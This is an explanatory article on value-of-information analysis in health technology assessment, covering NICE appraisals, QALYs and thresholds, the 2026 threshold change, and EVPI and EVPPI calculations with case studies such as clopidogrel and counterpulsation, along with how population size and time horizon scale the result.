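# Value-of-information analysis in health technology assessment and what it offers AI risk regulation

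## How NICE and similar bodies decide what to pay for

Health technology assessment (HTA) evaluates a treatment's benefits, harms and costs to advise a health system on whether to pay for it. The evidence is nearly always incomplete. Trials stop before anyone knows how long patients will live, and they often test a drug against something other than the care it would replace. Value-of-information analysis estimates how much better a decision would turn out, on average, if the people making it knew more, and compares that gain with the cost of a further study and the time it would take. Health economists adopted the method in the 1990s. Governments that regulate artificial intelligence now face a similar choice between acting on disputed evidence of risk and waiting for firmer evidence.

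England's HTA body, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), was set up in 1999 and advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments to fund. Australia's Pharmaceutical Benefits Advisory Committee and Canada's Drug Agency do comparable work. Any payer with a limited budget has to cap what it will pay for a given amount of health, but only some countries publish the most they will normally pay.

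### Why a licence is not enough

A regulator licenses a medicine, without considering its price, when the company has shown that its quality is sound and that its benefits outweigh its harms for the patients who take it. A payer such as the NHS works within a fixed budget, so money spent on a new drug cannot also go to hip replacements or mental health nurses. The health that other patients lose as a result is the drug's opportunity cost, and it means that even a safe, effective drug can leave the country's patients worse off overall. NICE (2022) tells committees in its appraisal manual (last updated on 31 March 2026) to consider this loss even when NICE has never assessed the displaced care.

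Regulations also oblige the NHS to fund a treatment that a NICE technology appraisal recommends, normally within three months, so a mistaken recommendation is expensive. Mistakenly rejecting a treatment harms the patients who go without it, and they are harder to count than money spent.

### From company submission to committee

In a single technology appraisal, the usual route for a new medicine, NICE first decides which patients the appraisal covers and which existing treatment the drug will be compared with. The company then has 56 days from NICE's invitation to submit its evidence and an economic model that NICE can open and run. If a trial followed patients for two years but the drug might affect them for twenty, for example, the model is needed to project the other eighteen. In its manual, NICE asks for several such projections, including one in which the benefit ends when treatment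 stops.

An external assessment group, typically a university team, then critiques the submission. It questions the company, can change the model's assumptions and rerun it, and writes a report for an independent committee. The committee questions the company, the assessment group and the clinical and patient experts in public, then meets in private to discuss confidential prices and agree a recommendation, normally by consensus. It can recommend the treatment, reject it, or tie its use to further research. If the committee rejects the treatment, NICE usually consults on a draft, and the company may get a chance to offer a better discount.

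NICE (2025) reports that it recommends 91% of the medicines it evaluates, or around 70 a year. Companies know roughly what a committee will pay and can set their prices to meet it, so the figure is only weak evidence that committees are lenient.

### QALYs, the threshold and the net health effect

To compare treatments as different as a cancer drug and a hip replacement, NICE uses a common unit, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life in full health or its equivalent. Patients report their health on a standard questionnaire. Members of the public judge how good or bad such states of health would be, and their judgments determine each state's score, called a utility, on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0. Multiplying years lived by utility gives QALYs.

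In an invented example, a patient on current care lives four years at a utility of 0.6, which makes 2.4 QALYs. On a new drug she lives five years, but side effects lower her utility to 0.58, which makes 2.9 QALYs. The drug gains her 0.5 QALYs and costs the NHS £12,000 more than current care. Dividing the extra cost by the QALYs gained gives the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER), here £24,000 per QALY. This example leaves out discounting, by which NICE counts future costs and health for 3.5% less with each year of delay.

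Whether £24,000 is good value depends on the cost-effectiveness threshold, the most a health system will normally pay for one extra QALY. Suppose the threshold is £25,000 and that this is also what the NHS spends elsewhere to produce a QALY. Then the £12,000 would have bought other patients 0.48 QALYs. The net health effect is the QALYs gained by the drug's patients minus the QALYs the same money would have bought elsewhere: 0.5 − 0.48 = 0.02. Multiplied by the threshold, that is a net benefit of £500 in money. The answer moves a good deal with the threshold:

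| Threshold per QALY | QALYs the £12,000 would buy elsewhere | Net health effect (QALYs) | Net benefit in money |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 0.60 | −0.10 | −£2,000 |
| £25,000 | 0.48 | +0.02 | +£500 |
| £30,000 | 0.40 | +0.10 | +£3,000 |
| £35,000 | 0.34 | +0.16 | +£5,500 |

The net health effect is easier to work with than the ratio. A drug that costs more and does more good can have the same ratio as one that costs less and does less good, and an average of ratios is meaningless. Net health effects can be added and averaged, so value-of-information calculations use them. NICE, whose manual calls the measure "net health benefit", now wants it calculated at £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY.

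Committees use judgement in applying these numbers. Below £25,000 per QALY, they normally base the decision on the cost-effectiveness estimate. Between £25,000 and £35,000, they must refer explicitly to other factors, including how certain the ratio is and whether the QALY misses some benefit. Above £35,000, the case for the drug has to be stronger still. QALYs gained in severe conditions can be given up to 1.7 times their usual weight. Treatments for very rare diseases have a separate starting point of £100,000.

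### How the threshold changed in 2026

For most of its history NICE used a range of £20,000 to £30,000, and older case studies use those figures. The higher range came out of a trade negotiation. The UK government's press release of 1 December 2025, *Landmark UK-US pharmaceuticals deal to safeguard medicines access and drive vital investment*, presented it as part of an agreement under which British medicines enter the United States tariff-free for at least three years.

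Ministers then had no power to set NICE's threshold, so the UK government proposed giving them one. It argued in its consultation paper, *Changes to NICE regulations*, that the threshold is a question of public policy and that an elected government may weigh industrial policy, growth and investment when setting it. The plan also removed NICE's duty to consult on changes that follow from a minister's direction. According to the government's published reply to the consultation, also titled *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026), 76% of the 203 respondents opposed that part. The government went ahead in March 2026. The power covers only the threshold, and NICE still controls its other methods.

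NICE applies the new range to new and ongoing technology appraisals and does not routinely reopen old refusals. It expects to recommend three to five more medicines a year. In November, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say* (Marshall, 2026) reported an early industry estimate of how many patients would gain from those medicines. The estimate does not show what would happen to the patients whose care the money would otherwise have paid for.

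Critics are mainly concerned about those other patients. In *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*, Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026) point out that even the old range came from the judgment of the people who set NICE up, at a time when there was no evidence about opportunity cost. Later estimates put the cost of producing one more QALY in the NHS at about £13,000. At that figure, the invented drug gains 0.5 QALYs but displaces 0.92, a net loss of 0.42. The editorial also cites an estimate that spending an extra £1 billion a year on new medicines would lead to the loss of nearly 120,000 QALYs a year. This does not quite match the £13,000 figure, which implies a loss of about 77,000, but even the smaller loss would be very large.

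The Office of Health Economics, a research organisation, is more favourable to the reform in *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*. It welcomes a formal way of changing the threshold and accepts that the figure may reflect aims beyond health, but it questions whether the range of £25,000 to £35,000 was based on any evidence. The government is unlikely to publish any soon. In *Drugs*, a written parliamentary answer, the health minister Ahmed (2026) said that it had no plans to publish its impact assessment or modelling, because some of the information was commercially sensitive.

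Part of this dispute is about what "threshold" means. It can mean what a society chooses to pay for health, or what the money would achieve if the NHS spent it on something else, which is the opportunity cost. Politicians can legitimately choose the first, but the second is a fact about the health service. Value-of-information analysis needs the second because it measures a study's worth by the health that a better decision would save. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues argue that nobody can estimate the value of information coherently with a threshold that does not represent opportunity cost. If they are right, a calculation using the official figures may help predict what NICE will do but still misstate how much health is at stake.

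The 2025 deal also changed how NICE scores quality of life, using new public valuations for a more detailed version of its questionnaire, the EQ-5D. The government thought this might make medicines look better value on average. Even if it does, Lamb (2026) warned in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, the change could restrict access to some medicines, particularly those that improve life without lengthening it. Lamb was writing for the pharmaceutical industry's trade body after NICE had made the switch.

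### Probabilistic analysis

The £24,000 in the example is a single figure calculated from many uncertain estimates. The drug might extend life by less than a year, or its side effects might be worse outside a trial. Probabilistic analysis shows the combined effect of these uncertainties on the result.

The analyst gives each input a probability distribution instead of a single value. The distribution is narrow if a large trial has measured the input precisely, and wide if the evidence comes from forty patients or from expert opinion. The computer draws one value for every input, runs the model and records the costs and QALYs. It repeats this thousands of times, preserving the correlations between inputs. The average of the results is the best estimate, and their spread shows how far the truth might be from it.

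NICE wants the committee's preferred cost-effectiveness estimate to come from a probabilistic analysis where possible, partly because the spread of results is informative. Also, in many models the output does not change in proportion to the inputs, so running the model with the average value of each input does not give the average result.

Committees also see the share of runs in which the treatment is cost-effective at each end of the threshold range. If that share is 55%, there is a 45% chance that approval is a mistake. This probability is not enough to judge the evidence by, because it leaves out how bad the mistake would be. Suppose two drugs each have a 45% chance of being the wrong choice. If 200 patients would each lose a few days of healthy life from a mistake on the first drug, and 50,000 would each lose several months from a mistake on the second, a payer has far more reason to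 study the second.

The cloud of simulation results reflects only the uncertainty that analysts included in the model. Analysts often test structural uncertainty, meaning doubt about how the model is built, in separate scenarios that the committee has to weigh by judgment.

### Two questions

A committee looking at such results has two things to decide. Which option looks best on present evidence? And is more evidence worth getting?

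A payer that wants the most health from its budget would initially choose the option with the highest expected net health effect, however uncertain that estimate is. Refusing a drug until the evidence is more certain is also a decision, and patients who stay on the older treatment lose health if the new one is better. A rule that requires 95% confidence before any change therefore favours the existing treatment because it came first.

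Uncertainty matters in the second question, whether to gather more evidence. Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues explain the basic reasoning in *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions*. Under a fixed budget, decisions that turn out badly lead to worse health, so evidence that would prevent some of them has a value that analysts can estimate. A trial may be worthwhile even when a treatment already looks like the best buy. It may not be worthwhile for a very uncertain treatment if few people have the disease, or if a better drug would replace the treatment before the results arrived.

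The two answers also affect each other. Once a drug is freely available, patients have little reason to join a trial in which they might not receive it, so approval can prevent further research. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues concluded in *Informing a decision framework for when NICE should recommend the use of health technologies* (2012) that expected cost-effectiveness only partly determines the right recommendation. Sometimes a payer should hold back a drug that looks cost-effective, because the research could not happen after approval.

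Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer of Harvard Business School set out the tools for the second question in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). Their decision-maker can act now or pay for a sample first. To choose, the decision-maker lists the results the sample could give, works out the best action after each, averages the payoffs, and checks whether that average exceeds the payoff from acting at once by more than the sample's price. A sample that could not change the decision has no value in this calculation.

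Health economists brought value-of-information analysis into medicine in the 1990s. Karl Claxton and John Posnett applied it in 1996 to designing clinical trials and setting research priorities. In 1999, the year NICE began work, Claxton published *The Irrelevance of Inference*, which argued against using statistical significance to decide which treatments a health system adopts.

NICE's current manual gives value-of-information analysis a limited role. Committees that are thinking of recommending more research must consider what they could gain by revisiting the decision once the findings are in. In appraisals of multiple medicines, devices or diagnostics, the external assessment group "may include" an analysis of the value of reducing the uncertainties, but is not required to.

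## Calculating the cost of deciding under uncertainty

A payer that always picks the option with the best average result will still sometimes choose wrongly. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the average loss from those mistakes. It equals what the payer would gain, on average, by resolving all the uncertainty just before deciding. No real study can do that, so a study that costs more than the EVPI is not worth running for that decision alone.

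### The formula and a two-state example

EVPI = E[max over options of net benefit] − max over options of E[net benefit]

Here E means the expected value, which is the average over everything that might be true, weighted by how probable each possibility is. "Max over options" means taking the option with the highest net benefit. Net benefit can be measured in money or, as a net health effect, in QALYs.

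The two terms differ only in the order of averaging and choosing. In the first term, the payer learns the truth and chooses the best option for it, and the results are then averaged because nobody knows in advance what the truth will be. In the second term, the payer must commit to one option without knowing the truth, so it averages first and then chooses.

Suppose a new treatment's net health effect, compared with current care, is equally likely to be a gain of 0.05 QALYs per patient or a loss of 0.03. The average is a gain of 0.01, so a payer deciding now adopts the treatment. A payer that knew the true effect would adopt it in the good case, gaining 0.05, and stay with current care in the bad case, gaining nothing. Its average gain would be 0.025, so the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is 0.025 − 0.01 = 0.015 QALYs per patient.

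Calculating the expected loss from a wrong decision gives the same figure. Adoption is wrong half the time and loses 0.03 QALYs when it is, so the expected loss is 0.015 QALYs.

The EVPI is above zero only if knowing the treatment's true effect could change the payer's decision. If the treatment adds either 0.05 or 0.01 QALYs, the payer would adopt it in both cases, so the EVPI is zero even though the benefit is uncertain. If it either adds 0.03 or loses 0.05, the average is −0.01 and the payer rejects it. The EVPI is again 0.015, because half the time the payer has rejected a treatment that adds 0.03 QALYs.

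### Reading the EVPI off a set of model runs

A real model has many uncertain inputs and far more than two possible states, but probabilistic analysis already supplies a sample of them. Each run is one version of the truth, as likely as any other run. Claxton and colleagues illustrate the calculation with just four runs, comparing an existing treatment with a new one (all figures are net health effects in QALYs per patient):

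| Run | Existing treatment | New treatment | Better of the two | Loss from choosing the new one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.75 | 1.03 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.698 | 0.125 |

The new treatment has the higher average, 0.573, so the payer would choose it. With perfect information the payer would get the better option in every run, for an average of 0.698. The difference, 0.125 QALYs per patient, is the EVPI, which is also the average of the last column.

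Real analyses do the same with a longer table. In *Value of information analysis in telehealth for chronic heart failure management*, Grustam, Buyukkaramikli and colleagues (2019) used 2,500 runs to compare usual care with two ways of supporting Dutch patients at home. Calculating the EVPI from those runs takes almost no further work. Grustam and colleagues point out that the EVPI, like the runs, leaves out structural uncertainty. It is therefore a ceiling on the value of research only if the model is sound.

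### Why the probability of error misleads

Enhanced external counterpulsation is a treatment for chronic stable angina, chest pain that typically comes on with exertion because too little blood reaches the heart muscle. Cuffs around the patient's legs inflate and deflate in time with the heartbeat, pushing blood back towards the heart. Patients receive it in addition to standard treatment. The National Institute for Health Research (NIHR), which funds research for the NHS, commissioned an assessment of the treatment, although NICE never appraised it. A single randomised trial had found better quality of life after 12 months. It was unclear how long the improvement lasted, so the analysts used the judgments of five clinical experts for the later years.

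Claxton and colleagues used this assessment as a test case. Counterpulsation cost £4,744 more per patient than standard care alone and added 0.2447 QALYs, which works out to £19,391 per QALY. At a threshold of £20,000 per QALY, that left a net gain of 0.0074 QALYs per patient, less than three days of full health. Over ten years of use in the NHS, the expected gain was 1,405 QALYs.

Counterpulsation was barely worth buying on average. It was the better option in only 42.8% of the model runs, so a payer that approved it was more likely to be wrong than right. The average still favoured it because its gains were larger than its losses. The published figures imply that it gained about 25,000 QALYs on average in the runs where it was better, and lost about 16,000 in the runs where it was worse.

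The EVPI was 9,287 QALYs, more than six times the expected gain from approval. At £20,000 per QALY, that is £185.7 million, far more than a trial would probably cost. This is an average, and the loss varied widely between runs. Approval was right in 42.8% of runs, where the loss was zero, but in 5.7% the loss was above 30,000 QALYs.

| | Threshold £20,000 | Threshold £30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from approval (QALYs) | 1,405 | 16,334 |
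| Probability that approval is right | 0.428 | 0.700 |
| Average loss when approval is wrong (QALYs, implied) | about 16,200 | about 9,200 |
| EVPI (QALYs) | 9,287 | 2,774 |
| EVPI in money | £185.7m | £83.2m |
| Probability of error × expected gain (QALYs) | about 800 | about 4,900 |

The cost of uncertainty is the chance of error multiplied by the average loss in the runs where approval is wrong, and calculating that average requires the results of the individual runs. The last row of the table shows what a committee would get if it multiplied the chance of error by the expected gain instead. The result is less than a tenth of the true figure at £20,000 and nearly double it at £30,000. The expected gain of 1,405 QALYs is what remains after large gains and large losses have almost cancelled out, so it can't be used to estimate the size of a loss.

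These losses fall mainly on other NHS patients, because the analysts assumed that counterpulsation always improves recipients' quality of life in the first year.

The EVPI also depends on how close the payer's threshold is to the treatment's cost per QALY. If the threshold is below £19,391 per QALY, the payer rejects counterpulsation, and raising the threshold makes that rejection more likely to be a costly mistake. Above £19,391, the payer approves it, and raising the threshold further makes approval safer. The EVPI therefore peaks when the threshold equals the treatment's cost per QALY. Companies often price their drugs close to the threshold, so many real decisions fall near this peak.

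Omalizumab, an asthma drug that Claxton and colleagues also examined, is far from the peak. For children aged 6 to 11 with severe allergic asthma, it cost £93,844 per QALY. The analysts were uncertain about its costs and benefits, but the probability that it was cost-effective was zero at both thresholds. The EVPI was also zero, because a better estimate of the benefit would not have changed the decision at that price.

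### Finding out which uncertainty matters

The EVPI shows whether research could be worthwhile, but not what to study. For that, analysts calculate the expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI), the gain from learning the true value of one input, or one group of inputs, while everything else stays uncertain. For an input A:

EVPPI(A) = E over A [max over options of E(net benefit, given A)] − max over options of E[net benefit]

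To calculate the first term, the analyst fixes A at one possible value, averages each option over the remaining uncertainty, and chooses the option with the best average. The analyst then repeats this for every value A might take and averages the results.

Claxton and colleagues extend their four-run example to show this. Suppose the runs come from two inputs, A and B, each of which is either low or high:

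| What the payer learns | Existing treatment, average | New treatment, average | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is low (runs 1 and 2) | 0.245 | 0.580 | New |
| A is high (runs 3 and 4) | 0.815 | 0.565 | Existing |
| B is low (runs 1 and 3) | 0.505 | 0.430 | Existing |
| B is high (runs 2 and 4) | 0.555 | 0.715 | New |

A payer that learns A gets 0.580 or 0.815 with equal probability. The average is 0.698, which is 0.125 more than it gets by choosing now. Learning A is worth as much as learning everything, because once the payer knows A, learning B never changes its choice. Learning B alone is worth only about 0.04.

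### Clopidogrel: a trial or cheaper data?

Clopidogrel is a drug that helps prevent blood clots. Doctors give it with low-dose aspirin to patients with certain acute coronary syndromes, a group of emergencies that includes some heart attacks. In 2004 NICE recommended up to 12 months of treatment for patients at moderate to high risk, and called for research into the best duration. Claxton and colleagues analysed the decision from the 2004 committee's position, comparing 12, 6, 3 and 1 months of clopidogrel with aspirin alone.

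At a threshold of £20,000 per QALY, 12 months of clopidogrel had the highest average net health effect and was the best option in 52.4% of runs. Six months was best in 18% and aspirin alone in 20.2%. Where six months was best, choosing 12 months lost relatively little. Losses above 30,000 QALYs occurred only where aspirin alone was best and the NHS should not have been buying clopidogrel for these patients at all. The EVPI was 5,194 QALYs, or £103.9 million.

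The analysts then calculated EVPPIs for the model's 27 inputs, in four groups:

| Group of inputs | EVPPI (QALYs) |
|---|---|
| Effect of clopidogrel on deaths and heart attacks | 4,504 |
| Costs | 547 |
| Course of the disease without clopidogrel | 369 |
| Quality of life | 15 |
| Sum of the four groups | 5,435 |
| All inputs together (the EVPI) | 5,194 |

Nearly all the value of information came from the effect on mortality, which had an EVPPI of 4,433 QALYs. The best estimate was that patients on clopidogrel had 0.931 times the risk of death of patients on aspirin alone. Twelve months of clopidogrel stopped being the best choice at almost exactly that ratio, and aspirin alone became best at about 1.00. Given the evidence, there was a fair chance that the true ratio was above either threshold.

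This result points to a randomised trial, which researchers would probably need to measure an effect on mortality without bias. Such a trial is slow, expensive and hard to run once every patient can get the drug. Researchers could study costs and the usual course of the disease more cheaply from routine records. With 547 and 369 QALYs at stake, that work might be worth doing too, perhaps before anyone commits to a trial.

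Ordinary sensitivity analysis, which changes one input at a time to see how the result changes, can rank inputs differently from EVPPI. After mortality, the input that most affected the comparison between 12 months and aspirin alone was a quality-of-life score for patients who stay well. Its EVPPI was just 10 QALYs, because the score was unlikely to be low enough to change the decision, and even then the loss was small. The yearly cost of caring for those patients affected the comparison much less, but its EVPPI was 474 QALYs because it was so uncertain that it could plausibly change the decision.

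A very uncertain input may also matter less than it seems. For counterpulsation, the most valuable thing to learn was the size of the improvement in the first 12 months, which had an EVPPI of 8,511 QALYs out of the total of 9,287. Learning how long the benefits lasted was worth less, although nobody knew the answer and a committee might well have asked for long-term follow-up first.

### Why the parts do not add up

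The values of the four clopidogrel groups sum to slightly more than the EVPI. The excess is larger in the four-run example, where 0.125 and 0.04 sum to 0.165 but the EVPI is 0.125. This happens when inputs are partial substitutes. Learning either one would prevent some of the same mistakes, so the sum counts those mistakes twice.

The EVPPIs of separate groups of inputs can also add up to far less than the EVPI. Claxton and colleagues found this with drugs for psoriatic arthritis. Learning how the disease progresses was worth about 8,700 QALYs and learning the effect of treatment about 1,200, while the other groups were worth nothing. The total was about 9,900 QALYs, compared with an EVPI of 35,342. Two inputs may be able to change the decision together but not separately. Each would then have an EVPPI of zero, and a funder that ranked inputs one at a time would dismiss both.

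It therefore makes sense to group inputs that a single study would measure. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) does this in a model of air pollution and stroke. Four of the model's inputs describe a single curve linking pollution to risk, and new data on the curve would probably inform all four.

### Computing the EVPPI

Calculating the EVPI takes only one set of model runs. The EVPPI is harder to calculate because it contains an average inside another average. The direct method, nested simulation, uses two loops. The outer loop draws a value for the input of interest. The inner loop holds that value fixed, runs the model many times with fresh draws of the other inputs, and averages the net benefit of each option. The computer records the highest average, then repeats the process with a new value from the outer loop.

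With 1,000 draws in each of the inner and outer loops, analyzing one input takes a million model runs, and analyzing all 27 inputs of the clopidogrel model separately would take 27 million. At a tenth of a second per run, that is about a month of computing. Shortening the inner loop saves time but pushes the estimate up, because averages over fewer draws are noisier and choosing the highest average favors options that happened to get lucky draws.

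The inner loop is unnecessary if the net benefit is a simple sum of the remaining inputs, or of products of independent inputs, because a single run with those inputs at their averages then gives the same answer. The clopidogrel model came close to meeting this condition, but the psoriatic arthritis model did not. In the psoriatic arthritis model, a single run with average inputs favoured the drug adalimumab, while the average over all the runs favoured etanercept.

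Mark Strong, Jeremy Oakley and Alan Brennan found a more general way to avoid the problem, which *Value of Information* (Jackson, Presanis and colleagues, 2019) explains and extends. The method reuses the runs from the ordinary probabilistic analysis. In each run, an option's net benefit equals its average for that run's value of the input, plus noise from all the other inputs. If an analyst plots net benefit against the input and fits a smooth curve through the points, the noise largely cancels out and the curve estimates the average that the inner loop would have produced.

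The analyst fits one such curve for each option. For each run, the analyst finds the height of every curve at that run's value of the input and keeps the highest. The average of these highest values is the first term of the EVPPI formula. The analyst then subtracts the best overall average, which is already available, to get the EVPPI without running the model again.

Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio (2017), in *A Review of Methods for Analysis of the Expected Value of Information*, partly credit faster methods of this kind for the wider use of value-of-information analysis in health economics. Fitting a flexible curve works well with one or two inputs, but with five or more the analyst needs heavier statistical tools, whose computing time rises quickly with the number of runs. For such cases, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Multilevel and Quasi Monte Carlo Methods*, returned to nested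 simulation and reduced the computation it requires. Their multilevel method mostly runs short inner loops and uses a small number of long ones to correct the error.

No single method suits every model. *Value of information analytical methods* (Rothery et al., 2020), written for a task force of the health economics society ISPOR, advises analysts to choose a method based on the features of the decision problem.

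## Scaling the value to a population and a time horizon

The EVPI in the two-state example is 0.015 QALYs per patient, or about five and a half days of full health, which is too little to justify a trial for one patient. But once a payer knows whether a treatment works, it can use that knowledge for every later patient at no further cost, so the information is worth more when it applies to more patients.

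A small value per patient can add up to a large total. The EVPI for clopidogrel was 5,194 QALYs, which is only about 0.01 QALYs per patient, but Claxton and colleagues counted 60,000 new patients a year. By contrast, only 307 children a year were eligible for omalizumab. At a threshold of £30,000, the EVPI for the high-risk group among them was about 11 QALYs, or £0.3 million, partly because there were so few of them and partly because the drug was almost certainly too expensive.

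### The formula

Population value = value per patient × discounted number of patients

Discounted number of patients = sum over years t of N(t) / (1 + r)^t

N(t) is the number of patients in year t whose treatment the information can still change, and r is the discount rate (3.5% at NICE). The sum starts in the first year the payer has the results and stops at the end of the technology time horizon, the period over which the treatment decision, and so the evidence about it, is expected to matter. This horizon is different from the period over which a model follows each patient. The clopidogrel model followed patients for 40 years, but its main analysis counted only people who fell ill in the ten years after the decision.

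Analysts discount the value of information because its benefit is better health later. At an annual rate of 3.5%, a QALY gained in year ten counts for 71% of one gained today, so preventing a mistake in year ten is worth 71% as much as preventing the same mistake today.

If 2,000 people a year need the treatment in the two-state example, 20,000 will need it over ten years, or about 16,630 after discounting. Multiplying by 0.015 QALYs per patient gives 249 QALYs, worth £6.2 million at £25,000 per QALY.

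That figure assumes that the payer learns the truth today. If the results arrive after four years, they come too late for the first 8,000 patients, and the value falls to 139 QALYs (£3.5 million). If the horizon is five years instead of ten, the results inform treatment for only one year's patients, and the value is 25 QALYs (£0.6 million). The four-year wait therefore reduces the value by 44% with a ten-year horizon and by 81% with a five-year one.

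Delay can also make a more informative study the worse choice. Claxton and colleagues compared trials of counterpulsation, the angina treatment, that followed patients for one to four years. Longer follow-up would have given the NHS more information, but the extra value was small compared with the loss from waiting for it.

### Existing patients and new ones

N(t) can include people who already have the disease as well as people who develop it later. About 109,800 people were already eligible for counterpulsation, and another 9,500 became eligible each year. Over ten years, the new patients come to about 79,000 after discounting, so existing patients make up 58% of the total. Leaving out existing patients would have reduced the EVPI from 9,287 QALYs to about 3,900.

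Existing patients count towards the total only if their treatment can still change when the results arrive. Doctors start clopidogrel straight after an emergency and can't revisit that choice years later, so a trial helps only people who fall ill after its results arrive. Stable angina is a long-term condition, so if the NHS withheld counterpulsation during a trial, it could still offer the treatment afterwards to those who had waited. Some of them would have died by then, and others might have become too ill to benefit as much.

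Delay is therefore less damaging when treatment choices are reversible. Suppose the two-state example also included 10,000 existing patients with a chronic condition. Immediate results would be worth another 150 QALYs to them. If 7,000 were still alive and eligible after four years, and could gain as much as before, results arriving then would be worth about 90 QALYs to these patients. If the condition were acute, the late results would be worth nothing to them.

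The analyst also has to decide who counts as eligible. In *Value of Information Choices that Influence Estimates*, Koffijberg, Rothery and colleagues (2018) note that a study may matter only to a subgroup, that doctors may later use the treatment more widely than planned, and that a calculation for one country leaves out patients elsewhere who would benefit from the same findings. A national payer may have good reason to ignore those patients, but its figure then understates what the study is worth to the world. The formula as it stands assumes that doctors act on the results at once, which they often do not.

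### What ends a technology's life

Evidence about a treatment stops being useful when something else settles the decision or replaces it with a different one. The most predictable such event is patent expiry, after which cheaper generic copies can enter the market. Clopidogrel's patent had about seven years left when NICE appraised the drug in 2004. Claxton and colleagues assumed the price would fall after expiry to 25% of the original, the Office of Fair Trading's estimate for generics in general.

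Twelve months of clopidogrel already looked like the most cost-effective option, so a lower price made approval less likely to be a mistake that research would need to correct. The expected price fall reduced the value of research no matter when the results arrived, because even an early trial would have guided treatment for some patients after year seven. The research still looked worth its cost even if it took the full seven years.

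A price cut can also make research more valuable. If a drug is far too expensive, a discount brings its cost per QALY closer to the threshold, where the EVPI is highest, so research that was not worthwhile at the old price may become so. An analyst who ends every time horizon at patent expiry would miss this.

Rival treatments are harder to predict. Claxton and colleagues tested two scenarios for clopidogrel in which a new drug arrived in year five. In the first, the new drug made clopidogrel obsolete. Evidence about clopidogrel then lost its value, as it would with a five-year horizon, and a trial was likely to be worthwhile only if it reported quickly. In the second, the new drug was about as good as clopidogrel and about as uncertain. Research on clopidogrel then became more valuable after year five, because it would also help the NHS choose between the two drugs.

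Evidence about a drug can remain useful after the drug becomes obsolete. For instance, if trials have compared both an old and a new treatment with clopidogrel, analysts can compare the two treatments indirectly through clopidogrel.

Other people's research matters as well. If a trial already under way will soon answer the question, a second one has little to add.

Claxton and colleagues found it surprisingly difficult to look all of this up. They found American patent dates for three psoriatic arthritis drugs but could not find the British ones in the national database. Devices such as the counterpulsation machine may have no patent that matters, and their makers tend to improve them in small steps. A search of trial registries found no relevant trials for any of the case studies, which could mean that there were none or that the registries were incomplete.

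### Is a fixed horizon good enough?

Most analysts avoid these difficulties by choosing a round number of years. Philips, Claxton and Palmer (2008) argued in *The Half-Life of Truth* that this is a poor substitute for thinking about what will change. A ten-year horizon stands in for a complicated set of future changes in technologies, prices and evidence, and the numbers analysts choose seem arbitrary.

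Philips and colleagues used a simplified model to show what a fixed horizon assumes. A finite horizon assumes that nothing changes until a set date, when a shock such as a price fall removes all the value at once, while an infinite horizon assumes that nothing ever changes. A real drug is unlikely to follow either pattern. Discounting keeps the value finite even with an infinite horizon, at 857 QALYs in the two-state example.

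When future changes were modelled explicitly, the value of resolving all the uncertainty in a decision could rise or fall over time, while the value of learning about the inputs that today's research could measure tended to decline. The arrival of new rival treatments may explain this. Each one adds uncertainty, which increases what a payer would gain from resolving all of it, but a trial that starts now cannot test a drug that does not yet exist. An analyst who multiplies today's per-patient value by ten years of patients assumes that this value stays constant.

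A full model of the future may not suit every analysis. Philips and colleagues acknowledged that building one raises serious technical problems, and it also needs the information that proved so hard to find. The 2012 clopidogrel analysis, which Claxton and Palmer helped to write, was a compromise that kept a ten-year horizon but added the expected price fall and the two scenarios for a rival.

Another approach is to measure how long past treatments lasted. *Historical lifetimes of drugs in England* (2010) fitted a statistical curve to the lifetimes of 455 drugs launched between 1981 and 2007. The estimated median lifetime was 46 years and the mean was 57, with a 95% confidence interval of 39 to 79 years. Under certain assumptions, the value of information for the whole population was 21 times its value for one year's patients. In the two-state example, one year's patients account for 30 QALYs,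 so multiplying by 21 would give 630 QALYs, two and a half times the ten-year figure.

There are two reasons to be careful with that multiplier. No drug launched in 1981 or later had been on sale for 30 years by 2010, so the median comes from extending the curve well beyond the data. A drug can also stay on sale long after the decision about it is no longer difficult. For example, doctors may prescribe a cheap generic for decades without any payer needing another trial.

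### What published analyses do

Koffijberg and colleagues reviewed 79 papers on value-of-information methods and reported that analysts commonly use arbitrary horizons, such as 5 or 10 years, without justifying them. A tutorial, *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*, gives a usual range of 5 to 15 years. It recommends testing other values and notes that new treatments tend to arrive more slowly for rare diseases than for cancer.

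Individual analyses go well outside that range. *Cost-utility analysis of antihypertensive medications in Nigeria* uses 30 years, and *Does directly administered antiretroviral therapy represent good value for money*, on HIV treatment in sub-Saharan Africa, assumes 50. The HIV analysis puts the discounted population at 1.6 million, starting from 24.4 million people with HIV, of whom 37% were on treatment and 17.4% were at high risk of not taking it. Those three figures multiply to 1.57 million without counting any future years, so it is unclear what the 50-year horizon contributed.

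Some analysts explain their choice of time horizon. *Decision uncertainty and value of further research*, a British study of a method for repairing aneurysms, uses ten years to allow for obsolescence and competing products. That reason is relevant, but it would support eight or twelve years equally well. *Home Telemonitoring and a Diagnostic Algorithm in the Management of Heart Failure* assumes five years without giving a reason, but it lists the number of eligible Dutch patients for each year, rising from 53,140 in 2020 to 61,019 in 2024. Readers can therefore see that growth in patient numbers almost cancels out the 4% discount rate.

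### How the choice of horizon moves the answer

An analyst can change the value of research several times over without touching any clinical evidence. In the two-state example, with 2,000 patients a year and £25,000 per QALY:

| Technology time horizon | Value if the results arrive today | Value if they arrive after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | £3.4m | £0.6m |
| 10 years | £6.2m | £3.5m |
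| 15 years | £8.6m | £5.9m |
| 20 years | £10.7m | £7.9m |

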